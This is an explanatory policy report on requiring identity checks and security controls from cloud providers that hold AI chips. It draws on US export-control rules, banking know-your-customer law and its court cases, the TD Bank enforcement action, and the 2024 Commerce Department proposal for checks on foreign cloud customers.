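# Requiring security controls on computing hardware held by cloud providers and other third parties

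## Who holds the hardware and how a regulator can reach it

Security controls on third-party computing hardware are rules for machines that one company keeps and another often uses. The machines that concern AI regulators contain AI accelerators, which are chips designed for training and running AI models. Developers of the largest models need tens of thousands of these chips in one data centre. Governments own few of them. Private companies buy and house them, and often rent out their computing power over a network, sometimes to customers on another continent. A government that wants to keep this computing power from a sanctioned company, or to protect a model from thieves, has to work through the holder, meaning whoever physically possesses or operates the hardware, such as a cloud provider or data-centre operator.

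Governments have long relied on private businesses, acting as intermediaries, to check, record or stop the conduct of others. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases, and to communications companies, which in some countries must store data on their customers' activity for a fixed time. Anti-money-laundering law puts comparable duties on banks. Cloud providers already act as intermediaries for some purposes, since laws require them to detect and report child sexual abuse material. Whether the approach can work for AI chips depends first on who holds which chips.

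### From designer to user

Nvidia, for example, designs the H100, a chip announced in 2022, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro typically mounts eight of the chips in one machine, along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and sells the machine to a cloud operator. Some operators own their buildings, while others rent space with electricity and cooling from a landlord, who can lock the door or cut the power but cannot log in to the machines. The operator sells time on the chips directly to users or to a reseller, which buys capacity in bulk and offers it under its own name.

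| Party | Owns | Possesses the chip | Controls | Uses the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The design | Rarely, since a contractor makes it | Firmware and driver updates | For testing |
| Server maker | The chip, until it sells the server | During assembly | Factory configuration | For testing |
| Landlord | The building, power and cooling | Has it on the premises | Doors, guards, electricity | No |
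| Cloud operator | The servers, unless it leases them | Yes | Administration, network, customer accounts | Sometimes, for its own models |
| Reseller | A contract for capacity | No | Its own customers' accounts | No |
| Final user | Its software, data and models | No | Whatever it runs on the rented machine | Yes |

Some companies fill more than one role in the table. Google designs chips, owns data centres, runs a cloud business and uses that cloud to train its own models. Other AI developers have close ties to the companies that rent hardware to them. Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. They would therefore apply any duty to internal use as well, so that a company could not avoid it by not counting itself as a customer.

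Regulation is harder because a company that has the chip may not know who uses it. The landlord could unplug the server but may have no idea who is running software on it. The operator knows its direct customer, but if that customer is a reseller, the operator may have only a company name and a bank account, and no information about the end users. A duty to identify "the customer" therefore covers different people depending on which company has the duty. US export officials have tried to close this gap in their November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad, which also covers access through an intermediary, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

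### Renting a machine, and who secures which part of it

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means renting processors, storage and networks over the internet and running one's own software on them. IaaS customers get something close to a bare computer, whereas chatbot subscribers only type into a model the supplier has chosen. AI developers rent this way because large clusters cost a lot up front and are cheaper to run at scale.

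Cloud providers and their customers divide the work of security, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. In the usual division, as Heim and colleagues describe it, the provider secures the premises with locks, cameras and guards. It also patches the firmware, disposes of old hardware safely, limits which of its staff can touch the machines, keeps each customer's work isolated from the others' and runs the firewalls. The customer is responsible for its own software and accounts. It protects the data its workloads produce, trains its employees and decides who may log in and with what permissions. Many providers offer tools for the customer's share, such as encrypted storage and user-access management, and some of these are free, but the customer has to use them properly.

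A thief could steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, by bribing one of the cloud provider's technicians to carry out a storage drive. He could also trick one of the developer's engineers into giving up a password. The provider's guards can't stop this second attack, which exploits a failure in the security that the developer, as the provider's customer, is responsible for. A law that put every security duty on the provider would not address it.

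### What a regulator may ask for

"Security controls" covers several quite different demands, and not every holder can meet all of them.

Identity checks are the most familiar control. In know your customer (KYC) checks, a business establishes who its customer is and what risk the customer poses. A customer identification program (CIP) is the written procedure for collecting and verifying identities. A serious check also identifies the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company named on the account. Only a business that deals directly with the customer can easily do this, which in the chain above means the operator or the reseller.

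A provider may also have to keep records, which it hands over only when someone has legal grounds to ask for them, and file reports, which go to the government without a request. Physical and cyber security protects the hardware and what runs on it, and is partly the landlord's responsibility. Location verification is a technical or physical check that a chip is in the place for which the government authorised its export. It concerns smuggling more than customers, so a provider with perfect KYC files could still fail it if servers went missing. Finally, a regulator may want the holder to be able to cut a customer off quickly.

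Heim and colleagues group most of these demands into four roles for "compute providers", their term for firms that supply computing power for AI, including those that supply only themselves.

As a *securer*, the provider protects models, training data and other intellectual property from theft, and widely used AI services from attack. According to the paper, many providers' default protection is probably enough against opportunists if customers also take precautions, but not against expert attackers with money and patience.

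As a *record keeper*, a provider retains high-level information on who used how much computing power. Providers already collect much of this for billing, so the paper rates the role highly feasible. Governments could use the records to follow trends in AI development or to find out who trained the system responsible for an accident.

The *verifier* checks that customers are who they claim to be and that they are using the chips as declared. A developer might state, for instance, that it was training several small models rather than one large model that the law obliges it to report. The provider would compare that statement with actual usage and flag a mismatch. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work. They also want providers to standardise and pool their reports, because a developer could otherwise split one training run among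 several clouds and stay under the reporting threshold in each.

As an *enforcer*, the provider denies or limits access. It might refuse to supply a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Closing an account is easy and routine, but shutting down one particular model is much harder because, as of 2024, a provider could not identify it without looking at the customer's code or data. The paper treats enforcement separately from verification because a government may order a cut-off based on its own intelligence, and a violation that a provider finds may call for a fine or an investigation rather than a cut-off.

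The main argument for regulating through providers is that few companies can supply computing power on the scale frontier AI needs (far fewer than there are banks), each usually serves several AI firms, and the size of a customer's usage already distinguishes the handful of developers worth watching from everyone else. This seems right, but concentration also means that some providers would be policing companies in which they have invested billions. The paper presents its scheme as a conceptual model rather than a finished policy, and acknowledges that without international adoption AI work could move to places with looser rules. The four roles it gives providers do not include checking where the chips are.

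### Export licences and the measurement of chips

Much of the American law on AI chips is export-control law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An export licence is BIS's permission to send a controlled item abroad, send it on from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. The item and its destination often determine whether the seller needs a licence. An end-use control requires one because of what the item will be used for, even where the destination alone would not, and whether the control applies usually depends on what the seller knows about that use. Officials review applications under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of denial, meaning they normally refuse, or case-by-case review, which gives the applicant a real chance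 of approval.

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved, and the result covers all the processing units on the chip. Glenn Lockwood's reference page *peak FLOPS* gives about 989 trillion operations a second for the H100 on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the doubling, so the TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800.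 The top control category begins at 4,800, or at 1,600 if the chip has enough performance per unit of area. The copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile instructs licence applicants to add the values for a group of chips, so a thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

Export controls fit the sale of a physical object but are poorly suited to remote access, which means using a chip's computing power over a network without taking possession of the chip. BIS had earlier advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). As a result, the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and data centres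 were built in neighbouring countries to serve them.

### Five routes to the holder

The simplest approach is to place a duty on the holder, with a penalty for breach. Bank regulation works this way, as does part of the November 2026 rule. Under it, the owner or operator of a foreign data centre may need a licence before it starts supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the duty binds whoever has the chips, even someone who took no part in the original sale. A direct duty makes clear who must do what, but its strength depends on the regulator's power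 over the holder, which is considerable at home but doubtful when the holder is abroad.

A government can instead attach conditions to the supply of chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an American exporter that wants case-by-case review for certain sales to China must list the buyer's KYC and physical security measures, as well as any remote users from China and seven other places. The exporter files the paperwork, but the requirement also puts pressure on the buyer, who gets no chips without it. The government has the most leverage before delivery. Afterwards, its leverage depends on whether the buyer wants another shipment or whether the regulator can collect penalties.

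Chipmakers could also build the control into the chip, for example as a function that helps establish where the chip is. This relies less on the holder's honesty, but it does little about older chips that cannot support the function, and somebody still has to read the signal and act on it.

Banks and insurers now run much of their business on a few cloud providers, and a long failure at one of them could stop payments. Financial regulators can therefore designate a technology supplier as a critical third-party provider and oversee it directly. This gives them a kind of access to the hardware's holder that AI regulators mostly lack, but their mandate is financial stability, so it does not cover a customer training a dangerous model in the same data center.

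The remaining way to reach the hardware is through the cloud provider's customers. A hospital or a defence contractor is legally required to protect certain data, so it can use only a cloud that accepts matching obligations. The requirement passes along the supply chain through flow-down clauses, which are contract terms obliging a customer to impose the same duty on its own suppliers. Heim and colleagues give the example of US arms-related data, which companies must keep from foreign persons. No formal certification exists for clouds that store this data, but many providers choose to have outside auditors examine them. *The New Gatekeepers*, by the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, describes the wider pattern, in which firms must reserve a contractual right to inspect third parties and must pressure or punish those they find in violation. Van Loo considers this a promising tool for regulators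 short of resources, but warns that a poor design would create a large area of unaccountable private power. For AI chips, the approach has limited coverage because a customer with no regulated data and no government contract has no duty to pass on.

### When to make a gatekeeper liable

Whichever route a regulator takes, somebody pays for failing to stop another person's wrongdoing, and that needs a justification. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on parties who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. A gatekeeper prevents misconduct by withholding cooperation that the wrongdoer needs. A cloud provider that refuses to rent out its chips does exactly that. Kraakman set four conditions for such liability to succeed:

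1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state can practicably impose on the wrongdoers do not deter it. A buyer beyond the reach of American courts is the obvious candidate.
2. The gatekeeper's private incentives to prevent the misconduct are missing or inadequate. A cloud provider has good commercial reasons to keep burglars out and rather weak ones to turn away a customer who pays on time.
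3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers. If the customer whom one provider refuses can rent the same chips from another provider the next day, the refusal has achieved little.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. For a cloud provider that cost includes staff and software, and also the honest customers it turns away by mistake or whose work it has to inspect.

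## Customer identity checks in banking, their legality and their results

American banks have had gatekeeping duties since 1970, and schemes for identity checks at cloud providers borrow heavily from them. The US proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers even uses the banking term "customer identification program". Banking's record is also long enough to show whether such checks stop anyone.

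### From opening an account to reporting on it

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 limits bank secrecy by letting the Treasury order financial institutions to keep records and report certain transactions. According to the Supreme Court in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), Congress passed it in response to two concerns. Some larger banks had reduced or stopped their photocopying of cheques, so investigators were losing evidence, and Americans were using banks in countries with strict secrecy laws to break the law at home. The Treasury's original regulations required banks to copy every cheque, but a task force consulted the industry and limited this to cheques above $100. Banks also had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, a threshold that still applied in the 2020s.

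Detailed identity checks came later, under section 326 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. Banks had to apply the resulting rule to every account opened from 1 October 2003, according to *Bank Secrecy Act Examination Procedures for Customer Identification Programs* from the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, has the rule's text as of July 2026 under the title *Customer identification program requirements for banks*.

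Before opening an account, a bank must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number and, for individuals, a date of birth. An American must give a taxpayer number. A foreigner can give a passport number and the country that issued it. A company's address must be a physical location, such as its principal place of business.

The bank then has a "reasonable time" after opening the account to verify what the customer told it. It can look at documents, such as a driving licence or a company's articles of incorporation. It can also compare the customer's answers with a credit agency's files or a public database, or ask another bank for a reference. The bank must form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", but it can judge how much checking each kind of account needs. It must also compare the customer's name with government lists of terrorists.

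A bank needs written procedures for when it cannot verify a customer's identity. They should cover when to refuse an account, what the customer may do with an account while checks continue, when to close it, and when to tell the government. The bank must keep the customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes. It must keep its records of how it verified the customer for only five years after making them, so it may lawfully discard those records while the account is still open.

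A bank may also rely on another financial institution's identity check. That institution must have a federal financial regulator, be subject to an anti-money-laundering rule, and agree by contract to certify every year that it is doing the checks.

Companies are harder to check than individuals because articles of incorporation prove that a company exists but reveal little about who owns or controls it. The identification rule requires a bank to look into the people who control a company's account only in risky cases where it cannot verify the company by other means. A companion rule in the eCFR partly fills this gap by requiring banks to monitor accounts for suspicious transactions and, according to risk, to keep customer information up to date, including information on beneficial owners. Federal rules define beneficial owners as anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person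 who controls it. If five partners each owned 20%, none would meet the ownership threshold, and the bank would record only whoever ran the company.

Monitoring can lead to a suspicious-activity report. A bank generally has to file one when it knows or suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money or has no apparent lawful purpose. It has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and must not tell the customer. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that keeps a database for investigators. Federal law protects the bank from customer lawsuits over the report.

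Bank examiners check all this on a regular cycle. They work from a common manual, and its chapter on identification, the FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), directs them to assess whether a bank has a written program appropriate to its size and type of business. (The FFIEC is the council through which the federal banking agencies agree on how to examine banks.)

### How TD Bank failed

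TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had an anti-money-laundering program that looked adequate on paper, but in October 2024 it pleaded guilty to failing to maintain a proper one and to conspiring to launder money. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), which reproduces the prosecutors' announcement, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Executives had imposed what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget was not to grow from year to year even as profits and risks did. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022. It also let more than $5 billion move through accounts after deciding to close them.

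Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. One of them processed more than $470 million between 2018 and early 2021, depositing cash in nominee accounts, which are held in the name of someone standing in for the real owner. It bribed employees with gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep processing its transactions. In another scheme, five employees issued dozens of cards to a network that withdrew money from cash machines in Colombia.

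Identity checks did little against this, because a nominee can show a genuine passport and an employee who takes bribes can approve almost anyone. The Treasury Department (2024) described one employee who took bribes to open accounts in the names of shell companies, which have no real business of their own. Cash reports also failed. Da Ying Sze, a launderer, often carried his cash into branches in bags. FinCEN found that the bank had left his name off more than 500 reports covering over $400 million, so a search for his name would not have found those reports.

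TD Bank agreed to pay about $1.89 billion in the criminal case. FinCEN fined the bank $1.3 billion and required a monitor for four years, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $450 million. These sums partly overlap because the agencies credited some payments against one another. Banking Dive puts the total at $3.09 billion.

A cap on growth may hurt the bank more. The OCC (2024) capped the total assets of TD's two US banks at their September 2024 level, which Banking Dive puts at $434 billion. If the bank misses the deadlines for repairs, the OCC can order it to cut those assets by up to 7%, about $30 billion, and by up to another 7% in each further year. The bank also needs the OCC's consent to open a branch. Its directors must justify the bank's spending on repairs before they pay a dividend, a requirement that is meant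 to address the flat budget.

The case is encouraging about sanctions but discouraging about supervision, because federal regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring, yet the monitoring hardly changed for eight years. FinCEN had also fined the bank before, evidently for less than a working compliance department would have cost. That earlier fine, which FinCEN's 2024 consent order dates to September 2013, was $37.5 million for failing to report nearly $1 billion in suspicious transactions linked to a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme.

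### Why courts accept these duties, and where they stop

In the United States, the main legal obstacle is the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. Banks, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Bank Secrecy Act, partly on Fourth Amendment grounds, within two years of its passage. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge by six votes to three in *Shultz*.

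The banks complained that the law turned them into government agents spying on citizens. The Court answered that a bank is not a bystander, because it is a party to every cheque drawn on it and profits from the system. Tax law already made employers and brokers keep or file records about other people. The Court held it irrelevant that Congress was mainly interested in the customers' conduct.

On searches, the majority treated keeping records separately from handing them over. A bank discloses nothing by keeping a record, and the government could obtain the records only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena. Reports go to the government automatically, but the Court also upheld the duty to file them, because the regulations covered only unusually large cash transactions and required limited, relevant information.

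*Shultz* left open whether a customer with cash transactions above $10,000 could challenge the domestic reporting requirements. The depositors in the case had not claimed to make such transactions, so the Court held that they lacked standing. Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, wrote that a significant extension of the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions, and the majority depended on their two votes.

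The law also limits how officials can inspect records. A Los Angeles ordinance made hotels record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, keep the register for 90 days, and show it to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, Sotomayor (2015) wrote for a majority that struck down the inspection clause because a hotel had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. Police can easily meet this requirement. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form that requires no probable cause, and the hotel can ask a judge to quash it. If the officer suspects that the hotel will alter its register, he can guard it until the hearing.

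Nobody in *Patel* challenged the duty to keep the register, and the Court left it in place. Los Angeles also argued that hotels were a "closely regulated" industry, where inspectors need less permission. The Court rejected this, noting that in 45 years it had put only four industries in that class: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Renting out computers is not among them, so a cloud law that let officials inspect customer files on demand would probably fail in the same way. The law would probably survive if officials had to use subpoenas.

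Hotels and banks can object to demands for their own records, but their customers may not be able to. Under the third-party doctrine, as Lawfare explains it, a person who voluntarily gives information to someone else loses the privacy interest in it. The doctrine comes from *United States v. Miller* (1976), on bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), on dialled telephone numbers. It would let the government obtain a cloud provider's files on a customer without a warrant.

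*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained records of where Timothy Carpenter's phone had been, using a court order that required less justification than a warrant. The Court held that obtaining such a comprehensive record of a person's past movements is a search, according to the UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States*. The five-to-four majority reasoned that such records are "deeply revealing" and that phones generate them automatically and inescapably, according to Inside Privacy.

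In his dissent in *Carpenter v. United States*, Alito (2018) objected that an order to produce documents had never counted as a search in the full sense, because the company receiving it looks through its own files and no officer enters the building. He asked what would now happen to the subpoenas that agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission depend on. Any regulator of cloud providers would also depend on such subpoenas.

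The Supreme Court went further in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police had asked Google which phones were within 150 metres of a robbed credit union. The Court held by six votes to three that this was a search, even though the request covered only a couple of hours and users had switched on the location service themselves. The police did have a warrant, and the Court sent the case back for lower courts to decide whether the search was lawful (Fritze, 2026, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*).

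*Chatrie* bears on cloud computing in two ways. The official summary repeats *Carpenter*'s contrast between location data and "telephone numbers and bank records", so ordinary business records still have weaker protection. But it also compares location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which a user reasonably regards as his own even when they are stored on Google's servers. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) interpret the decision as a two-part test of how sensitive the data are and whether the customer shared them because he wanted the company to see or use them.

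On that reading, a cloud customer's name, payment details and hours of chip use look much like bank records, because the provider needs them for billing. The code and data on the rented machine look more like the documents. A duty to keep and hand over customer files therefore has a fairly secure legal basis, but a duty to inspect and report what customers run does not. No court has yet made this distinction for AI chips, and the cases about phones concerned individuals rather than companies.

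### Whether the checks catch anyone

The best test of identity rules comes from outside banking. International standards call on company-formation agents, which set up companies for a fee, to establish who their customers are. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries. They varied the emails at random. Some appeared to come from a customer in a low-risk country, others from someone who looked like a corrupt official or a financier of terrorism. Some mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money to get round them.

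Agents did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. Agents in tax havens followed the standards more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding agents of the rules did not make them more careful, and offering to pay them a premium made them noticeably less careful.

Two things weaken the result as evidence about banks. First, the researchers never completed a purchase, so some agents might have asked for documents later, and agents who ignored a suspicious email may have been screening customers by not replying. Second, American formation agents had no federal duty to identify their customers, so they could fall short of the international standard without breaking US law, and no examiner checked on them. The experiment shows how little a standard achieves without supervision.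 It also shows how easily a customer could get a company with no traceable owner and then present it to a bank as a client with genuine papers.

In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, tried to measure the effect of the whole anti-money-laundering system by comparing the criminal money that authorities recover with estimates of how much criminals make. He concluded that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover.

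The weak point in Pol's estimate is the size of the criminal economy, which nobody has measured. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday had already argued, in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (2018), that the available figures are too poor to evaluate the system properly. But even if criminals earned only a tenth of what Pol assumed, the share recovered would still be below 1%. A better objection is that recovered money is the wrong measure. Bank records help to convict people whose money is never found, and the system may deter some criminals or make laundering more expensive for them. Pol's ratio leaves out those benefits, and nobody has a good estimate of them. His figure is best read as evidence that the system confiscates very little.

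Heavy penalties can also make banks' reports less useful. The economist Előd Takáts explains why in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank faces a fine if it fails to report a customer who is laundering money, but loses almost nothing by reporting an innocent one. As fines rise, it reports more and more doubtful cases, until investigators can no longer tell from the reports where to look. American banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, a bankers' lobby, surveyed large banks in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up with them on a median of 4% of their reports. That figure probably understates how much the reports are used, since investigators can search the database without contacting the bank, but it does suggest that most reports lead nowhere.

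A bank can also avoid the risk by refusing the customer. The Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) found that banks had been closing or restricting the accounts of whole groups, including small money-transfer firms and charities working in dangerous countries. They did this mainly for profit, because a small account earns less than it costs to check. This mostly hurts honest customers, and some of their money moves to channels that nobody monitors.

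### Registers of owners

A government could make ownership checks easier by keeping a register of company owners that banks can compare with what companies tell them. Congress ordered one in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, and companies began filing in January 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, including Delaware companies, the obvious choice for someone who wants an American front. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to file, and they did not have to name American owners.

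European policy has also shifted. The EU had required its members to open their registers of company owners to the public, but in 2022 its Court of Justice ruled that general access violated the owners' privacy. Britain's register is public, but for years the registrar accepted names without checking them, and compulsory identity verification for directors and owners began to be phased in only in November 2025. An unverified register can still help investigators, because a false entry is itself an offence, but it is little help to a bank that must decide right away whether to open an account.

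### What carries over to rented computers

Cloud providers could easily adopt the checks banks make when they take on a customer. A provider can collect the customer's name, address and identification number before it switches on a large cluster. It can also verify these details within a fixed time, compare the name with government lists and keep the records for five years after the contract ends. The argument from *Shultz* also applies, since the provider is a party to the rental and earns money from it.

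Identity checks might even be easier for clouds than for banks, because so few customers rent enough chips for frontier training that a provider could send someone to visit each one. If checks were required only above a high threshold of computing power, they would also spare the small customers whom banks tend to drop.

Some of the banking rules would be hard to apply to computing capacity sold through resellers. A bank may rely on another institution's identity check only if a federal financial regulator oversees that institution, and ordinary resellers have no such regulator. Cloud rules could require the same annual certificate, but without a supervisor to enforce it, the certificate would have about as little effect as the international standard had on the formation agents. Identifying the owner of a shell company is also as much of a problem when the company rents chips as when it opens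 a bank account, and there is no complete American ownership register to consult.

Transaction monitoring works less well for cloud computing than for banking. A bank sees the amount, the date and the other party to each payment, and it has learned from decades of prosecutions which patterns to look for. A cloud provider's billing records do not show what the chips were used for, and a provider that inspected a customer's work would face both commercial secrecy concerns and the legal doubts that *Chatrie* raises. A duty to report "suspicious" computing would also give providers a strong reason to report too much, since hardly anyone has defined what suspicious computing looks like.

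Identity checks in banking also depend on public powers that cloud regulators lack. Most American banks need a charter and federal deposit insurance, and in *Shultz* the Court described record-keeping at insured banks as a condition on public money. Examiners visit regularly, and the OCC can stop a bank from growing. No comparable agency licenses cloud providers or examines how they check their customers' identities. A legislature could create one and give it a similar sanction, such as a freeze on new AI capacity at a provider that repeatedly fails its checks. TD Bank's history suggests that such a freeze would worry executives more than a fine, provided the regulator acted sooner than the eight years it took in TD's case.

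Timing also matters more for computing than for banking. A bank that discovers a launderer late can sometimes freeze what is left in the account, and its old records may still help to convict him. A provider that discovers a forbidden customer after a training run can close the account, but the customer may already have downloaded the finished model. Banks may verify a customer after opening the account, but for the largest clusters, a provider would need to finish verification before the customer starts work.

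## The US proposal that cloud providers identify foreign customers

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to carry out many of the identity checks that banks do. Providers would have had to identify every foreign customer, make their foreign resellers do the same, and tell the government when a foreigner rented enough chips to train a large AI model. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security compared the checks with know-your-customer rules in other industries when it announced the proposal. The proposal has never taken effect, but it is still the most detailed American draft of such a scheme.

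### From hackers to AI models

The proposal began as a measure against hackers, who often rent American servers to attack American networks and move to new ones before investigators catch up. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, ordering Commerce to propose rules for verifying foreign customers. Commerce requested public comments that September, received 21, and published its proposal more than two years later.

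Meanwhile, the idea gained a second purpose, which was to control Chinese companies' access to rented chips. The October 2022 chip controls left these companies free to rent chips they could not buy, because of BIS advice on remote access that dated from 2009, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed identity checks instead of a ban. They argued that nobody can recall a chip that has gone to China, whereas a provider can limit or end rented access at any time and already sees how much computing each customer uses. They also argued that a complete ban would lose American providers business and push China to build its own capacity or rent elsewhere.

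Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would check only customers above a threshold of total computing work, which they suggested setting at about the amount used for GPT-4. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate the number of operations from a customer's bills without looking at the customer's code. Warnings would go off at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and the provider would cut off a customer who reached it unchecked. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less computing power than a frontier developer. They acknowledge in a footnote that the bill also covers experiments and failed attempts, so a developer's total use can be two to four times what the final training takes. A threshold meant for a single model would therefore catch some developers whose models were well below it.

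Customers above the threshold would have to name their directors and beneficial owners, outline what they wanted the chips for, and disclose anyone they sublet the chips to. The provider would report customers who matched a high-risk profile. The warning signs Egan and Heim suggest include unclear funding, large flows of data to or from a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. They also wanted providers to need a licence to rent above the threshold to anyone on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties. Light checks under Order 13984 would be enough for all other cloud customers.

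President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI safety, on 30 October 2023. Its provisions included a requirement that Commerce propose that providers report foreign customers who train large models with potential uses in cyber attacks. It also extended identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers. Until Commerce defined such models, a model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. The threshold for training operations was high, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth as many.

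### What the proposal required

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined the two orders. It applied to any "US person" offering IaaS, including American resellers, and covered free trials as well as paid accounts. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the law firm Fenwick pointed out that the definition of IaaS was broad enough to include content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers, and services that translate web addresses into numeric ones. Commerce counted about 25 core providers, and up to 1,837 companies if every American telecoms reseller also resold cloud capacity.

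The proposal treated an American provider's foreign branches as American, but not its foreign subsidiaries. A customer who signed with an Irish subsidiary might therefore have escaped the identity checks, unless the subsidiary was reselling its parent's capacity and so counted as a foreign reseller.

The provider first had to determine whether a customer was foreign. Citizens, permanent residents, companies formed in the United States and anyone physically in the country counted as American. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the provider did not have to identify them further. It had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the places from which the customer would use the service. It also had to log the IP address, date and time of each access to the account. A company had to name its beneficial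 owners, and the provider had to identify them in the same way.

Commerce left out national identification numbers, which banks must collect, because it accepted commenters' advice that checking them would be unduly burdensome. Otherwise it borrowed heavily from the bank rule, including the requirement of a "reasonable belief" about a customer's identity and the freedom to verify with or without documents. Providers had to keep the records for only two years after an account closed or the customer last used it. The proposal was stricter than the bank rule on timing, since it called for verification before an account opened. But it was not quite consistent, because it also let providers set terms for customers who used an account while checks continued.

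**Foreign resellers.** American law has little direct power over a reseller in, say, Malaysia, so the proposal put the obligations on the reseller's American supplier. The supplier could deal only with foreign resellers that ran a proper identification program, and would have to give Commerce a copy of a reseller's program within ten days of a request. If the supplier learned that a reseller was neglecting the checks, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. These rules would give resellers a strong reason to have a written program, but the supplier would find it harder to tell whether the program worked, and would risk losing a customer by investigating closely.

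Each provider had to certify every year that it had reviewed its program and updated it for new services and threats. It also had to tell Commerce which tools it used to check identities and detect large training runs, how many customers it had, who its foreign resellers were, and how many foreign accounts remained unverified. Commerce could assess providers it considered risky, request an audit and recommend improvements. These powers covered the written program and how it operated. The provider kept the customer files until investigators requested them through legal process. This fits the Supreme Court's distinction in *Shultz* between keeping records and handing them over.

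Commerce planned to supervise on a far smaller scale than bank examiners do. It estimated its own cost at $409,200, assuming that two officials would each spend ten hours on every one of 500 filings. At the stated pay, those hours come to $1.02 million, so the estimate seems to contain a mistake, but even the larger sum would pay for only about five full-time employees.

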